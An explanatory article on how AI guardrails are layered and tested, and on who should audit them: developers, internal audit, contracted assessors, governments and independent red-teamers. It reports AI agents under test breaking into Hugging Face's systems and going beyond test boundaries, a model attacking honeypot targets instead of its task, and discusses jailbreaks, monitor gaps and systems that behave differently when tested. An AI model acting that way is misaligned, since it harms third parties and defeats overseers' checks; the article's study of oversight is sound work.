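# Independent testing and external oversight of AI safety guardrails

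## What AI guardrails are and who can test them

A guardrail is a technical or procedural control that keeps an AI system from giving harmful help or acting outside its permitted scope. Many companies and governments call it a "safeguard". Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google put guardrails on their large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) because people can use the same abilities for good or harm. For example, a model that can find security flaws for a bank's engineers can also find them for a thief. For most of the short history of these products, the company that built a guardrail also judged whether it worked. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari reported in November 2026 that developers still did much of the testing themselves, although by then governments, specialist firms and independent researchers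 all had some part in it.

### One request and the layers it meets

An agent is a model that can run programs and take many steps on its own. Suppose a user asks a coding agent running on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, to find an unknown flaw in a widely used web browser and turn it into a working attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes in some detail what happens next.

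The request first reaches the model itself. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse requests that OpenAI's policies disallow, partly by using jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its guardrails are meant to prevent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested the model alone, so the attacks that succeeded would still have had to get past the other layers.

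The next guardrails are classifiers, programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds. A fast one decides whether the conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower "safety reasoner" matches the answer to a category in a list of threats and blocks it when the risk is too high. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a classifier that works on the model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes while it writes. When these resemble the activations that precede a harmful answer, the text stops appearing on the user's screen until a separate check clears it. One reason for adding this classifier, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is that attackers can often get round filters that work on text alone. The paper therefore recommends text filters only as one of several layers of defence.

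If our user now rewords the request twenty times, the account may cross a risk threshold. OpenAI then reviews the account automatically, sometimes with a human reviewer as well, and may apply a stricter refusal policy, restrict the account or ban it. OpenAI also loosens the rules for security professionals whose identity it has verified. In its tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under the standard settings and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the programme for these professionals. A test result therefore applies to the type of account the tester used, and may be a poor guide to other types.

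The remaining layer limits what the agent can access. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent Codex runs by default without network access and inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, and must get the user's approval before certain actions. These limits also guard against the model taking a harmful step nobody asked for, even when no user is malicious. To address the same danger, OpenAI has added a monitor that checks the agent's actions and its chain of thought (the working it writes out before it answers) and can pause the task. OpenAI concedes that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes, because it runs alongside the agent and does not hold each action for inspection.

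Other developers combine their layers differently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes xAI's safety framework as listing safety training, standing instructions to the model, and input and output filters. Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Fable 5 pass cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, which the other slices can cover as long as the holes do not line up. Suppose refusal training and the classifiers each miss one attack in ten. If their misses are independent, one attack in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss exactly the same attacks, one in ten still gets through and the classifiers have added nothing. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. But *Safety Monitors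 Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports the overlap described in its title. To find out whether a given product has this problem, a tester has to test the layers one at a time as well as together.

### Capability, alignment and guardrails

People often confuse whether guardrails hold with questions about a model's capability and alignment. Capability is what the model can do. Alignment here means whether the model tends to stay within its instructions when it has the chance to stray.

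Astra's tests covered all of these. Irregular, a security firm, measured capability and found that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. To test alignment, OpenAI planted "honeypots", tempting targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked them in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. To test guardrails, four private firms did red teaming, in which they acted as attackers against the protected system, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. A good result in one area doesn't guarantee a good result in another, because a model that never strays from its user's instructions may be more useful to a criminal with a plausible story.

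Capability tests and guardrail tests also need different set-ups. Capability testers want the guardrails off, because a refusal looks like an inability. For this reason, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, received a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one. OpenAI (2026), in an August notice on outside cyber evaluations, warned that tests with lowered safeguards do not show how the public product behaves. Guardrail testers need the guardrails on, in a stated configuration, and must attack as hard as a real adversary would. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates capability claims from safeguard claims along these lines, but leaves open how outsiders should evaluate alignment.

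### The kinds of tester

The people who build a guardrail are the first to test it, and they have the most access to how it works. OpenAI's red-teamers on Astra could read the model's chain of thought and the internal policies behind the safeguards. One measured part of their automated attacks used computing power equal to about 200,000 hours on an A100, a standard AI chip. But people who build guardrails report to managers who also have a product to launch.

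A separate internal team can have the same access as the builders but report to different managers. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group receives a fuller report on the safeguards than the public summary and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. Such a group can contradict the builders, but it has no power over the executives it advises.

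A contracted assessor is a firm or nonprofit that tests by agreement with the developer, and the agreement determines what it can see. The four firms that attacked Astra used an interface that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, which ordinary customers can't see. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. An assessor formally answers to its own board or owners, but in practice it also has to stay on good terms with the developer, who can decline to invite it again. The newest kind is the embedded assessor, who works inside the company with access to internal systems, documents or staff.

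Government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), have so far also relied largely on what developers agree to show them, but they contribute knowledge that no company holds. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run evaluations that bear on national security, because these require very sensitive information. A government tester answers to ministers, and the public may see only part of its work. techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade association, reported that the institute would keep its methods confidential and publish selected results.

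Unaffiliated researchers have the same access as any customer. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, they can also study the model itself, but not the filters that the company runs around its own service. They answer to their universities, employers or readers, and they and the developer have no obligations to each other. In a developer's logs, their tests can look much like attempts at misuse. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists attempts to circumvent safeguards among the uses that the company may prohibit, and its *Why did I receive a warning about my account* lists them as a ground for a warning.

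One organisation can work in more than one of these roles. In the list of evaluations beside *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR labels its work on GPT-5.6 Sol "Partnership" and its 2025 study of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement".

### False security

False security means trusting a guardrail more than its strength warrants and acting on that trust. For example, a developer deciding whether to release a model might rely too much on a filter meant to stop it from helping with biological weapons.

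| | Developer believes the filter strong | Developer believes the filter weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter is strong** | Releases the model, and the filter stops attackers | Holds the model back, and biologists lose a useful tool for no gain in safety |
| **Filter is weak** | Releases the model, and attackers get through: false security | Delays, or admits only vetted users, while engineers repair the filter |

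The filter has the same hole in both lower boxes, but the decision differs. Testing can move a developer from the left column to the right, while moving from the bottom row to the top requires a repair.

Developers now make such decisions explicitly. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest capability level, and released it because the company believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Anthropic chose the protections for Claude Opus 5 by comparing its assessed risks with those of earlier models. The more capable a model is, the more its release depends on its guardrails, and the more harm a mistaken belief about them can do. Customers who connect an agent to their own systems also act on the belief that its guardrails work, as do legislators who decide that no rule is needed.

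To base confidence in safeguards on evidence, UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to state what a safeguard must achieve, list the safeguards, document how well they work, plan regular re-tests, and only then decide whether all this is enough. The resulting written argument is called a safety case, and UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives a worked example.

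A guardrail's strength depends on the attacker it is measured against, however. In OpenAI's regular test with the most severe biological requests, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a safe response 94.3% of the time. It refused only 10.3% of severe biological prompts that attacking programs had written to break OpenAI's models. Both figures are for the bare model, without classifiers, and OpenAI notes that it expected low scores on prompts designed to defeat earlier models. Still, a reader who knew only the higher figure would have trusted this layer far too much. Astra refused 98.2% of the same hostile prompts, a large improvement, but those prompts were designed to break its predecessors. Adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusts to the guardrail being tested, are a harder test, and OpenAI reports improvement on those as well.

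### How outside testing grew

Outside testing began by invitation. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to probe the model, including the group that later became METR. In November 2023, around the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British and American governments each announced an AI safety institute. Britain renamed its institute in February 2025. By mid-2025, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys developers' safety practices, that it had worked with both institutes and with private groups including METR and Apollo Research, and that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model.

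These voluntary arrangements drew little public attention until the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI disclosed that models had also gone beyond the intended boundaries of a test at two of its outside testing partners. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that it would take in embedded assessors from the consulting firm Accenture, the first arrangement of its kind according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). California's governor signed two laws that month, one on standards for verification organisations and one creating a registry of evaluators, as Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports. On 29 September, the heads of six companies signed a voluntary White House document that includes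 a pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator.

OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in November, shortly after California sued the company over its agents' conduct, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The arrangement drew immediate objections, including one in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has a say in which of its employees some of the assessors may interview.

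There are four main views on who should test guardrails. Some people would leave testing mainly to the developer, who knows the system best and can fix it fastest. Others would rely on private assessors and also let researchers legally test systems without an invitation. A third group wants a government body to back the tests, with the power to demand access and act on the results. A fourth group warns that outside testing can itself mislead. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, cautions in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

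Much of this dispute is about facts. Do outsiders find failures that developers miss? Do failed tests lead to better guardrails? How much access do assessors need, and how much freedom to publish? Does it matter who chooses and pays them? Does an adverse finding, one that contradicts a developer's safety claim, change what the developer does when no law requires it to?

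## The case for testing by the developer

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, holds that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety work. It took this position in *Third-Party Assessments*, an August 2025 report on how its members use outside testers.

In the arrangement the Forum describes, the developer's own staff first test whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons. If it has, they add guardrails, test them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can take part at either stage. They may re-run the developer's tests or examine its reasoning, attack the guardrails with their own methods, or contribute knowledge the company lacks. The developer decides when to call on them. Because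 its report excludes regulatory compliance, the Forum does not argue directly against compulsory audits, but an opponent of such audits could use most of its reasons.

### Why the developer should test first

The Forum writes that "internal teams possess deep knowledge of their systems and development processes". An engineer who trained a filter knows which examples it learned from and which jailbreaks it has missed, and can test the likely weak spots straight away. An outsider may spend days finding weaknesses the engineer already knows about. Outside assessors find it hard even to repeat a developer's test, because they need a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. The developer also monitors the product in use, which matters because the Forum concedes that the most dangerous attacks may come to light only after release.

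Insiders are also faster. A developer's own team can start repairing a hole the day it finds it, without a contract or a security review. Speed matters because test results go out of date quickly. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) put the gap between major model releases at about 110 days and expect even a rapid audit review to take six to eight weeks, about two-fifths to half of that gap. Attackers' methods change too. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still directing the cyberattacks that misused its model, and by November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work.

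Secrecy is another reason for developers to do the testing, since a full description of a guardrail helps both assessors and anyone who wants to defeat it. The Forum would therefore give assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protect training data and model weights. Gomez and colleagues find that handing the whole audit to an outside firm requires the widest sharing of sensitive material, and they doubt that companies with the most dangerous models could accept it.

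A developer also loses money when its products fail. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration (Schuett, 2023, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*). If factual errors can cost that much, a company has good reason to find a flaw in a weapons filter before a criminal does. Lawsuits add to the pressure. California, for example, sued OpenAI over the conduct of its agents.

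Finally, the Forum says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that few experts know both AI testing and a field such as biology. It adds that assessors have no agreed technical standards, so their studies differ in design and the results are hard to compare. A law requiring audits now would send every developer to the same few assessors, who have no agreed tests. Large companies could probably absorb the cost more easily than small ones. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that critics already accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of backing rules that would make it harder for smaller rivals to compete.

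Defenders of voluntary testing can also point to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's own evaluations put the model at the "Critical" level, which triggered stricter guardrails. Until then the threshold had been theoretical, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. The company accepted that these measures might "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", as Amelia Glaese, one of its vice-presidents, warned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had also let the US government review the model, although no law required this.

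This is evidence that a developer can act on bad results from its own tests, but weaker evidence that it would do so when no one outside was watching. The outside firm Irregular had also measured Astra's capability, and OpenAI made the decision weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, when the company was under heavy scrutiny. The government's review is hard to weigh because the White House has not published the framework for it.

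### What each reason supports

The developer's knowledge and speed are reasons for it to test its own guardrails. Even a regulator with unlimited powers would want the builders of a filter to attack it every day. But developers know more than outside testers partly because they choose how much access to give them. OpenAI reduced that advantage when it let outside firms see which layer had stopped their attacks on Astra.

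The need for secrecy mostly supports limiting what outsiders may see and publish, rather than leaving all testing to the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for rigorous outside audits, grants that many details are "legitimately confidential" but calls for auditors to have "deep, secure access to non-public information". An assessor can read a dangerous document and publish only the verdict. Gomez and colleagues list ways to make this safer, such as tiers of access, time limits and clean rooms, which are controlled settings for examining sensitive material. Every additional reader still adds some risk of a leak, which is a reason to admit few outsiders but not to exclude them all.

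The argument from liability holds for ordinary failures but weakens as the possible harm grows. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion faces a one-in-a-thousand chance that a guardrail failure causes $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. On financial grounds alone, it would refuse to pay $200 million for a guardrail that removed the danger, though society would gain five times that amount. Liability therefore protects least against catastrophes, which the strictest guardrails are meant to prevent.

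The shortage of assessors and the lack of standards are reasons to introduce compulsory audits slowly, but they don't show that the developer's own verdict deserves more trust. Schuett points out that companies will also find few people who know both AI and auditing, and that methods for internally auditing the most advanced AI developers do not yet exist. Where nobody agrees on what a strong filter is, a developer that tests its own filter also decides what counts as passing.

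### Separating the checkers from the builders

So the builders should test first, and the company then needs a way to stop their optimism from becoming its official view. Banks have faced this problem for decades, and many use the "three lines of defence" model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies this model to AI companies.

When a company uses a filter to block help with biological weapons, the operating team builds the filter, tests it and is responsible for its failures. A separate risk function supports that team and also challenges it, for example by asking why the test ignored a certain type of user. Internal audit, the third line, stays out of day-to-day work. It checks whether the other two did what they claim and reports to the board, usually through a committee. In corporate governance, "internal audit" means this department, though in ordinary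 speech it can mean any check that a company runs on itself.

The reporting line to the board matters because directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from its executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett says a board should receive one report from the chief risk officer on how large the risk is, and another from the head of internal audit on how far to trust the chief risk officer's figures. Neither report should have to pass through the head of product, who has a launch date to meet. Someone who receives the findings must also have the power to hold the release, or the auditors can only advise. In Schuett's scheme, the auditors take serious findings to the board, which can overrule management.

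Schuett would have these auditors ask how the developer chose its tests and which dangers it left out. They would sit in when staff discuss the results and challenge convenient interpretations. They could also hire an outside red team and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Their work would bear directly on guardrails, because several developers had promised to pause if their protections proved inadequate. A pause is very expensive, so everyone involved has a motive to find the protections adequate. Auditors could attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to see whether the company was following its own rules in substance or only as a formality. When Schuett surveyed public information in 2024, none of the leading AI developers seemed to have such a department.

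Gomez and colleagues work out the design in more detail and distinguish audits by what they examine:

| Object of the audit | A typical question | How soon the findings go out of date | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model and its filters | Do the filters block hostile requests as reliably as the builders claim? | Soon, because attackers keep finding new jailbreaks | High |
| The systems around the model | When monitoring detects misuse, does anyone respond in time? | Later, because these systems change more slowly | Medium |
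| The company's decisions | Did leaders follow their own release rules? | Last, because structures of authority rarely change | Low |

Audits of decisions are cheap, but they can miss a technical failure. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies on paper in 2017 but left known flaws unpatched until hackers used them. They favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists for particular jobs. The most sensitive material can then stay with the insiders. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows this arrangement, because it requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board, but does not specify who must do the checking.

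There is little evidence that any of this works. The three lines became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and in a 2021 survey of audit chiefs in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96% of the financial institutions reported using them. Yet Schuett found no good study of whether they reduce risk. There is some evidence for internal audit on its own. In a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, for example, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units that auditors had not visited. But a survey of perceptions can't show whether the real risk fell too, and if it didn't, the managers had a false sense of security. Critics say the three lines can also create false security, because when several people are in charge of a risk, each may assume that another has dealt with it.

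### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The most visible part of this design that OpenAI has built is a board safety committee. When OpenAI (2024) created its Safety and Security Committee, the members were the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, along with Altman, the head of the company the committee was meant to check. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

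Altman left the committee a few months later, in September 2024, and it gained the authority to delay launches (Fortune, 2024). Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, who co-founded the question-and-answer site Quora, the retired US Army general Paul Nakasone, and Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. According to OpenAI, the committee shares the power to delay a release with the full board. Kolter told the Associated Press that the committee's remit covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", well beyond threats to human existence (Fortune, 2025).

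The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and oversees safety practices in both organisations. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later tested advanced models for the US government, joined it in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as joining the boards of both OpenAI and the Foundation. The Foundation's announcement specifies that he is a full member of its own board and a non-voting observer on the company's. He keeps his government post but will not work there on OpenAI matters or on any model evaluations.

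On paper, the committee is a serious check because its members don't report to the people who build or sell the models, and it can stop a launch. The governance structure around it also rests on commitments OpenAI made while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were reviewing its 2025 restructuring.

The committee's independence has limits, though. The Foundation owns a large stake in the company, so a delay that hurts the company also hurts the Foundation, and Taylor chairs both boards. A more awkward problem is that the company's leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations, and the committee can't use its power to delay a launch unless someone tells it there is a reason to. Schuett wants internal audit to fix this weakness.

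OpenAI has published far more about the committee's members and powers than about its decisions. In 2024 the company said the committee had taken part in reviewing a safety assessment. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported this as the company's choice, which leaves the committee's role unclear. If the committee has rarely intervened, the staff may be careful or the members may hear too little, and outsiders have no good way to find out which.

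### Shared incentives and shared blind spots

Whatever the reporting lines, the same company employs the builders and the checkers. In October 2026, a week after OpenAI dismissed them, the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the committee. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they report that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and they urge the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors. The letter gives one side of a dispute. The researchers deny leaking to the press and say that they stayed within their mandates when they dealt with outside organisations. They also support part of the developers' case by arguing that safety staff "see risks before anyone else". They worry about what will happen if those staff no longer feel free to report what they see or to ask outsiders for help.

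Honest colleagues can share a mistake, so the objection doesn't rest only on fear and money. Suppose everyone at a company believes that attackers give up after an hour. The builders design a one-hour test, the risk function approves it, and the auditors confirm that it ran for an hour. All three have done their jobs, but an attacker breaks the filter in the second hour. The Forum itself says that outsiders can "challenge implicit assumptions and identify potential gaps that internal teams might overlook".

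Defenders of internal testing can fairly reply that internal testers should be compared with the outside assessors who actually exist, many of whom also need the developer's goodwill. Gomez and colleagues note that outside audit firms have a conflict of interest when they also sell consulting or tools to the company. A developer can reduce the incentive problem in its own audits by having auditors report to the board and by barring staff from auditing controls they recently helped design. It can also bring outside specialists into those audits to address blind spots.

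That last measure weakens the case for testing by the developer considerably, since it relies on outsiders to supply what insiders lack. The company also still chooses the specialists, sets their questions and decides who hears the answers. Schuett supports internal audit but warns that management can capture it, and concludes that developers should not "grade their own homework" and that regulation will eventually be necessary. Christiano took a similar view on the day he joined OpenAI's committee, writing in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

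## The case for private assessors and free outside testing

Christiano wants the world to judge AI developers by what outsiders can verify, and researchers have made two main proposals about who should do the verifying. One would send professional auditors into the companies to examine what the public can't see. The other would let anyone attack the products in good faith and report the results, without an invitation. Both assume that companies should not grade themselves, but they differ on whether outsiders most need access to the companies' secrets or permission to test the products.

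### Auditors inside the company

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote independent audits, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. He and 47 co-authors published *Frontier AI Auditing* the same month. In an audit, as they define it, outsiders use access to a developer's confidential information to verify its safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Testing the public version of a chatbot doesn't meet this definition, and neither does the work of a company's own audit department, which they consider too close to the company to give credible assurance by itself.

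Some of the co-authors have a stake in the idea. They include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already test models for developers, and of the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account. The Decoder reports that this company and employees of leading AI developers helped fund AVERI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that also plans some pilot audits. AVERI does not intend to become a regular auditor.

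*Frontier AI Auditing* supports a cheaper remedy, making developers publish more, but argues that publication alone isn't enough. The details that would let readers judge a biological weapons filter would also help criminals, which is the reason developers give for secrecy. Even with those details, readers would need expertise to tell whether the test resembled real use. Published results also rarely show whether the company softened or withheld worse ones. Some of the riskiest systems may never reach the public, because developers can keep them for internal use or give selected customers versions with fewer guardrails.

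The paper also recommends that auditors examine the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one system can give people false confidence in the developer as a whole. Suppose auditors establish that the biology filter on a developer's main chatbot works well. The developer may still have sold a large client a customised version without the filter, or an engineer may loosen the filter a month later. A user may combine answers from separate conversations, each harmless by itself. A thief may copy the model's weights and run the model without the filter.

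### Four levels of assurance

The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show how far readers can rely on an audit. A level measures confidence in the audit's conclusion, not the company's safety, so auditors could find with very high assurance that a developer's guardrails are terrible.

Take the claim "our classifiers block help with biological weapons". Under the paper's general descriptions, audits of that claim would look roughly like this:

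| Level | Time and estimated cost | What auditors can examine | What a reader could conclude from a good result | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model, with the classifiers on and off; an overview of the safeguards; a few internal documents | The auditors attacked this system for a few weeks and found no obvious way past its classifiers | More skilled attacks may succeed, or the public product may have different settings |
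| **AAL-2** (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | The full safety case, some model internals, samples of logs, records of decisions and incidents, staff in several departments | The company ran its tests as it described, and customers get the classifiers that the auditors tested | Systems outside the sample may lack the classifiers, or the company may be hiding something |
| **AAL-3** (high) | Years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full, with continuous monitoring and the right to investigate anything | The classifiers are running wherever the company says they are, and auditors would notice if it weakened them | The company may have tampered with the monitoring itself |
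| **AAL-4** (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, the computer hardware, and sites that several independent teams inspect at short notice | The company is not secretly running a version without the classifiers, even if it wants to | Somebody may have invented a way to cheat that no inspector has thought of |

The largest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch carelessness, and at AAL-2 they can also catch a company that reports only its favourable results. But at both levels they assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. In a conversation published by Lawfare, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines ran cleanly only when their software detected an emissions test. Those cars would probably have passed an AAL-1 audit. AAL-4 is meant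 for cases where a mistake would be intolerable, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

Even a perfect AAL-4 audit would not prove that the classifiers have no vulnerabilities. Auditors at the higher levels attack harder and have more access to the systems they attack, but much of the extra money goes toward checking whether the company is telling the truth about those systems. An honest company can still be wrong about whether a jailbreak that nobody has tried would work.

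By the paper's account, auditing in its full sense did not exist at the end of 2025. Most outside testers had the same access as ordinary users, and companies often changed their systems without inviting testers back. AAL-1 was the highest level any audit had reached. The paper counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model works against the people who run it, among the first audits at this level. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for every developer whose models are within about a year of the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon. The embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI could bring some work closer to AAL-2, depending on what their contracts let them see.

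### What older audits teach

The paper draws on several industries that outsiders already inspect, and its most striking warning comes from aviation. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. By then the American regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests reported "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. This is a problem for supporters of internal audit, because these employees, like internal auditors, had a formal duty to someone other than their managers. The paper adds that a regulator or auditor without its own technical expertise can become a rubber stamp.

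Financial auditing is more encouraging in one respect, since accountants routinely read a company's most sensitive records without publishing them. But they have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. They also face an "expectations gap," in which the public thinks a clean audit rules out fraud, while the auditor has promised only reasonable assurance. An AI audit could create false security in the same way, and the paper recommends that every report state its assurance level and what the auditors did not examine.

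Some companies also hire friendly hackers, called penetration testers, to break into their networks. Besides going through a checklist, these testers look for unexpected weaknesses and combine small ones into a serious attack. If they get in easily, the defences are weak, but even if they fail, a better-funded attacker may still succeed.

Consumer products show that an auditing industry can grow once there is demand for it. The American testing organisation UL now puts its mark on 22 billion products a year. But governments often had to require testing before every manufacturer took part.

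AI auditors still lack a published standard like the one UL uses to test toasters. *Frontier AI Auditing* leaves it to companies, auditors and regulators to write one. It also proposes a body to inspect auditors and withdraw the credentials of those who do poor work, modelled on the one the United States created for accountants after the energy company Enron collapsed. Private auditors would still do most of the audits, because governments find it hard to hire enough experts and keep up with new models, and because the paper opposes letting any single institution control all the oversight of AI.

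### Letting anyone test

The second proposal borrows from software security. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek criminal charges against people for "good faith" security research, according to CyberScoop. Many software companies also promise not to sue researchers who report security flaws responsibly. Someone who tests whether a chatbot will help build a weapon has had much less protection. The chatbot's developer may forbid the test in its terms of service and may close the tester's account.

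In March 2024, researchers published an open letter, signed by more than 350 researchers and advocates, asking AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise to protect good-faith testers. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes its two requests. The first is legal protection for research that follows established rules for disclosing flaws. The second is fairer access, with independent reviewers considering researchers' applications so that companies don't choose their own evaluators or suspend people who follow the rules.

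A companion paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), calls these a legal and a technical safe harbour. A tester needs both, because a promise not to sue is of little use if the company suspends the tester's account halfway through a study. The paper's most important condition is that the company must not decide alone who acted in good faith, since it could then deny protection to researchers whose findings embarrassed it. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to make that decision alone. The paper also rejects the programmes through which some companies give selected researchers access, arguing that they represent too little of the research community, lack money, and are not independent of the companies' interests.

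Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief by members of the same group, reports that none of the seven major developers they reviewed offered outside researchers comprehensive protection. The companies' terms did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to national security. Researchers couldn't check the companies' own red teaming either, because the companies did not release tests that others could repeat.

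It is harder to say how much research these rules have prevented. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told a workshop in October 2024 that real examples of suppressed research would help the campaign for legal protection, according to Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology policy blog. This suggests that campaigners had few examples, but studies that researchers never began would leave little evidence.

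### Somewhere to send the report

Legal protection doesn't help much if nobody receives the report. In a talk, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Shayne Longpre (2025), a doctoral student at MIT and one of the letter's organisers, said that someone who finds a flaw in an AI system tends to keep quiet, email one company or post it on social media so that nobody else gets the credit. Experienced researchers have the same trouble. Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind told the 2024 workshop that his own procedure was basically to write a paper and put it online. He said it isn't clear whom to tell when a flaw in one company's model also affects every business that has built a product on that model.

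Longpre and his colleagues want to replace this with a standard form and a shared channel. The form would collect the information an engineer needs to reproduce the flaw and judge its urgency. The channel would pass the report to everyone who can help. Suppose a tester finds a universal jailbreak (one that works on most requests in a forbidden area) that works on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Today the tester might tell only OpenAI, and the other three would stay exposed until they found the flaw themselves or an attacker used it. With a shared channel, all four would hear at once, and so would the data supplier if the flaw lay in the training data.

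Software companies also pay for such reports. Google paid researchers $12 million in one year, according to Longpre, who said OpenAI and Anthropic had only begun to offer similar rewards for flaws specific to AI.

### What had changed by late 2026

Lawmakers have shown more interest in professional auditing than in open testing. California's governor signed the state's two laws on evaluators and asked a group of experts to advise him by November on what counts as an adequate audit and whether to require embedded evaluators, Jefferson Public Radio reports. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, expects such auditors to work much as accounting firms do (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). Under a July text of a federal bill, published by Rep. Trahan's office as *The Frontier Act* (2026), licensed private organisations would review how very large developers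 control catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A filter that let through only smaller harms, even a steady stream of them, could fall outside that definition.

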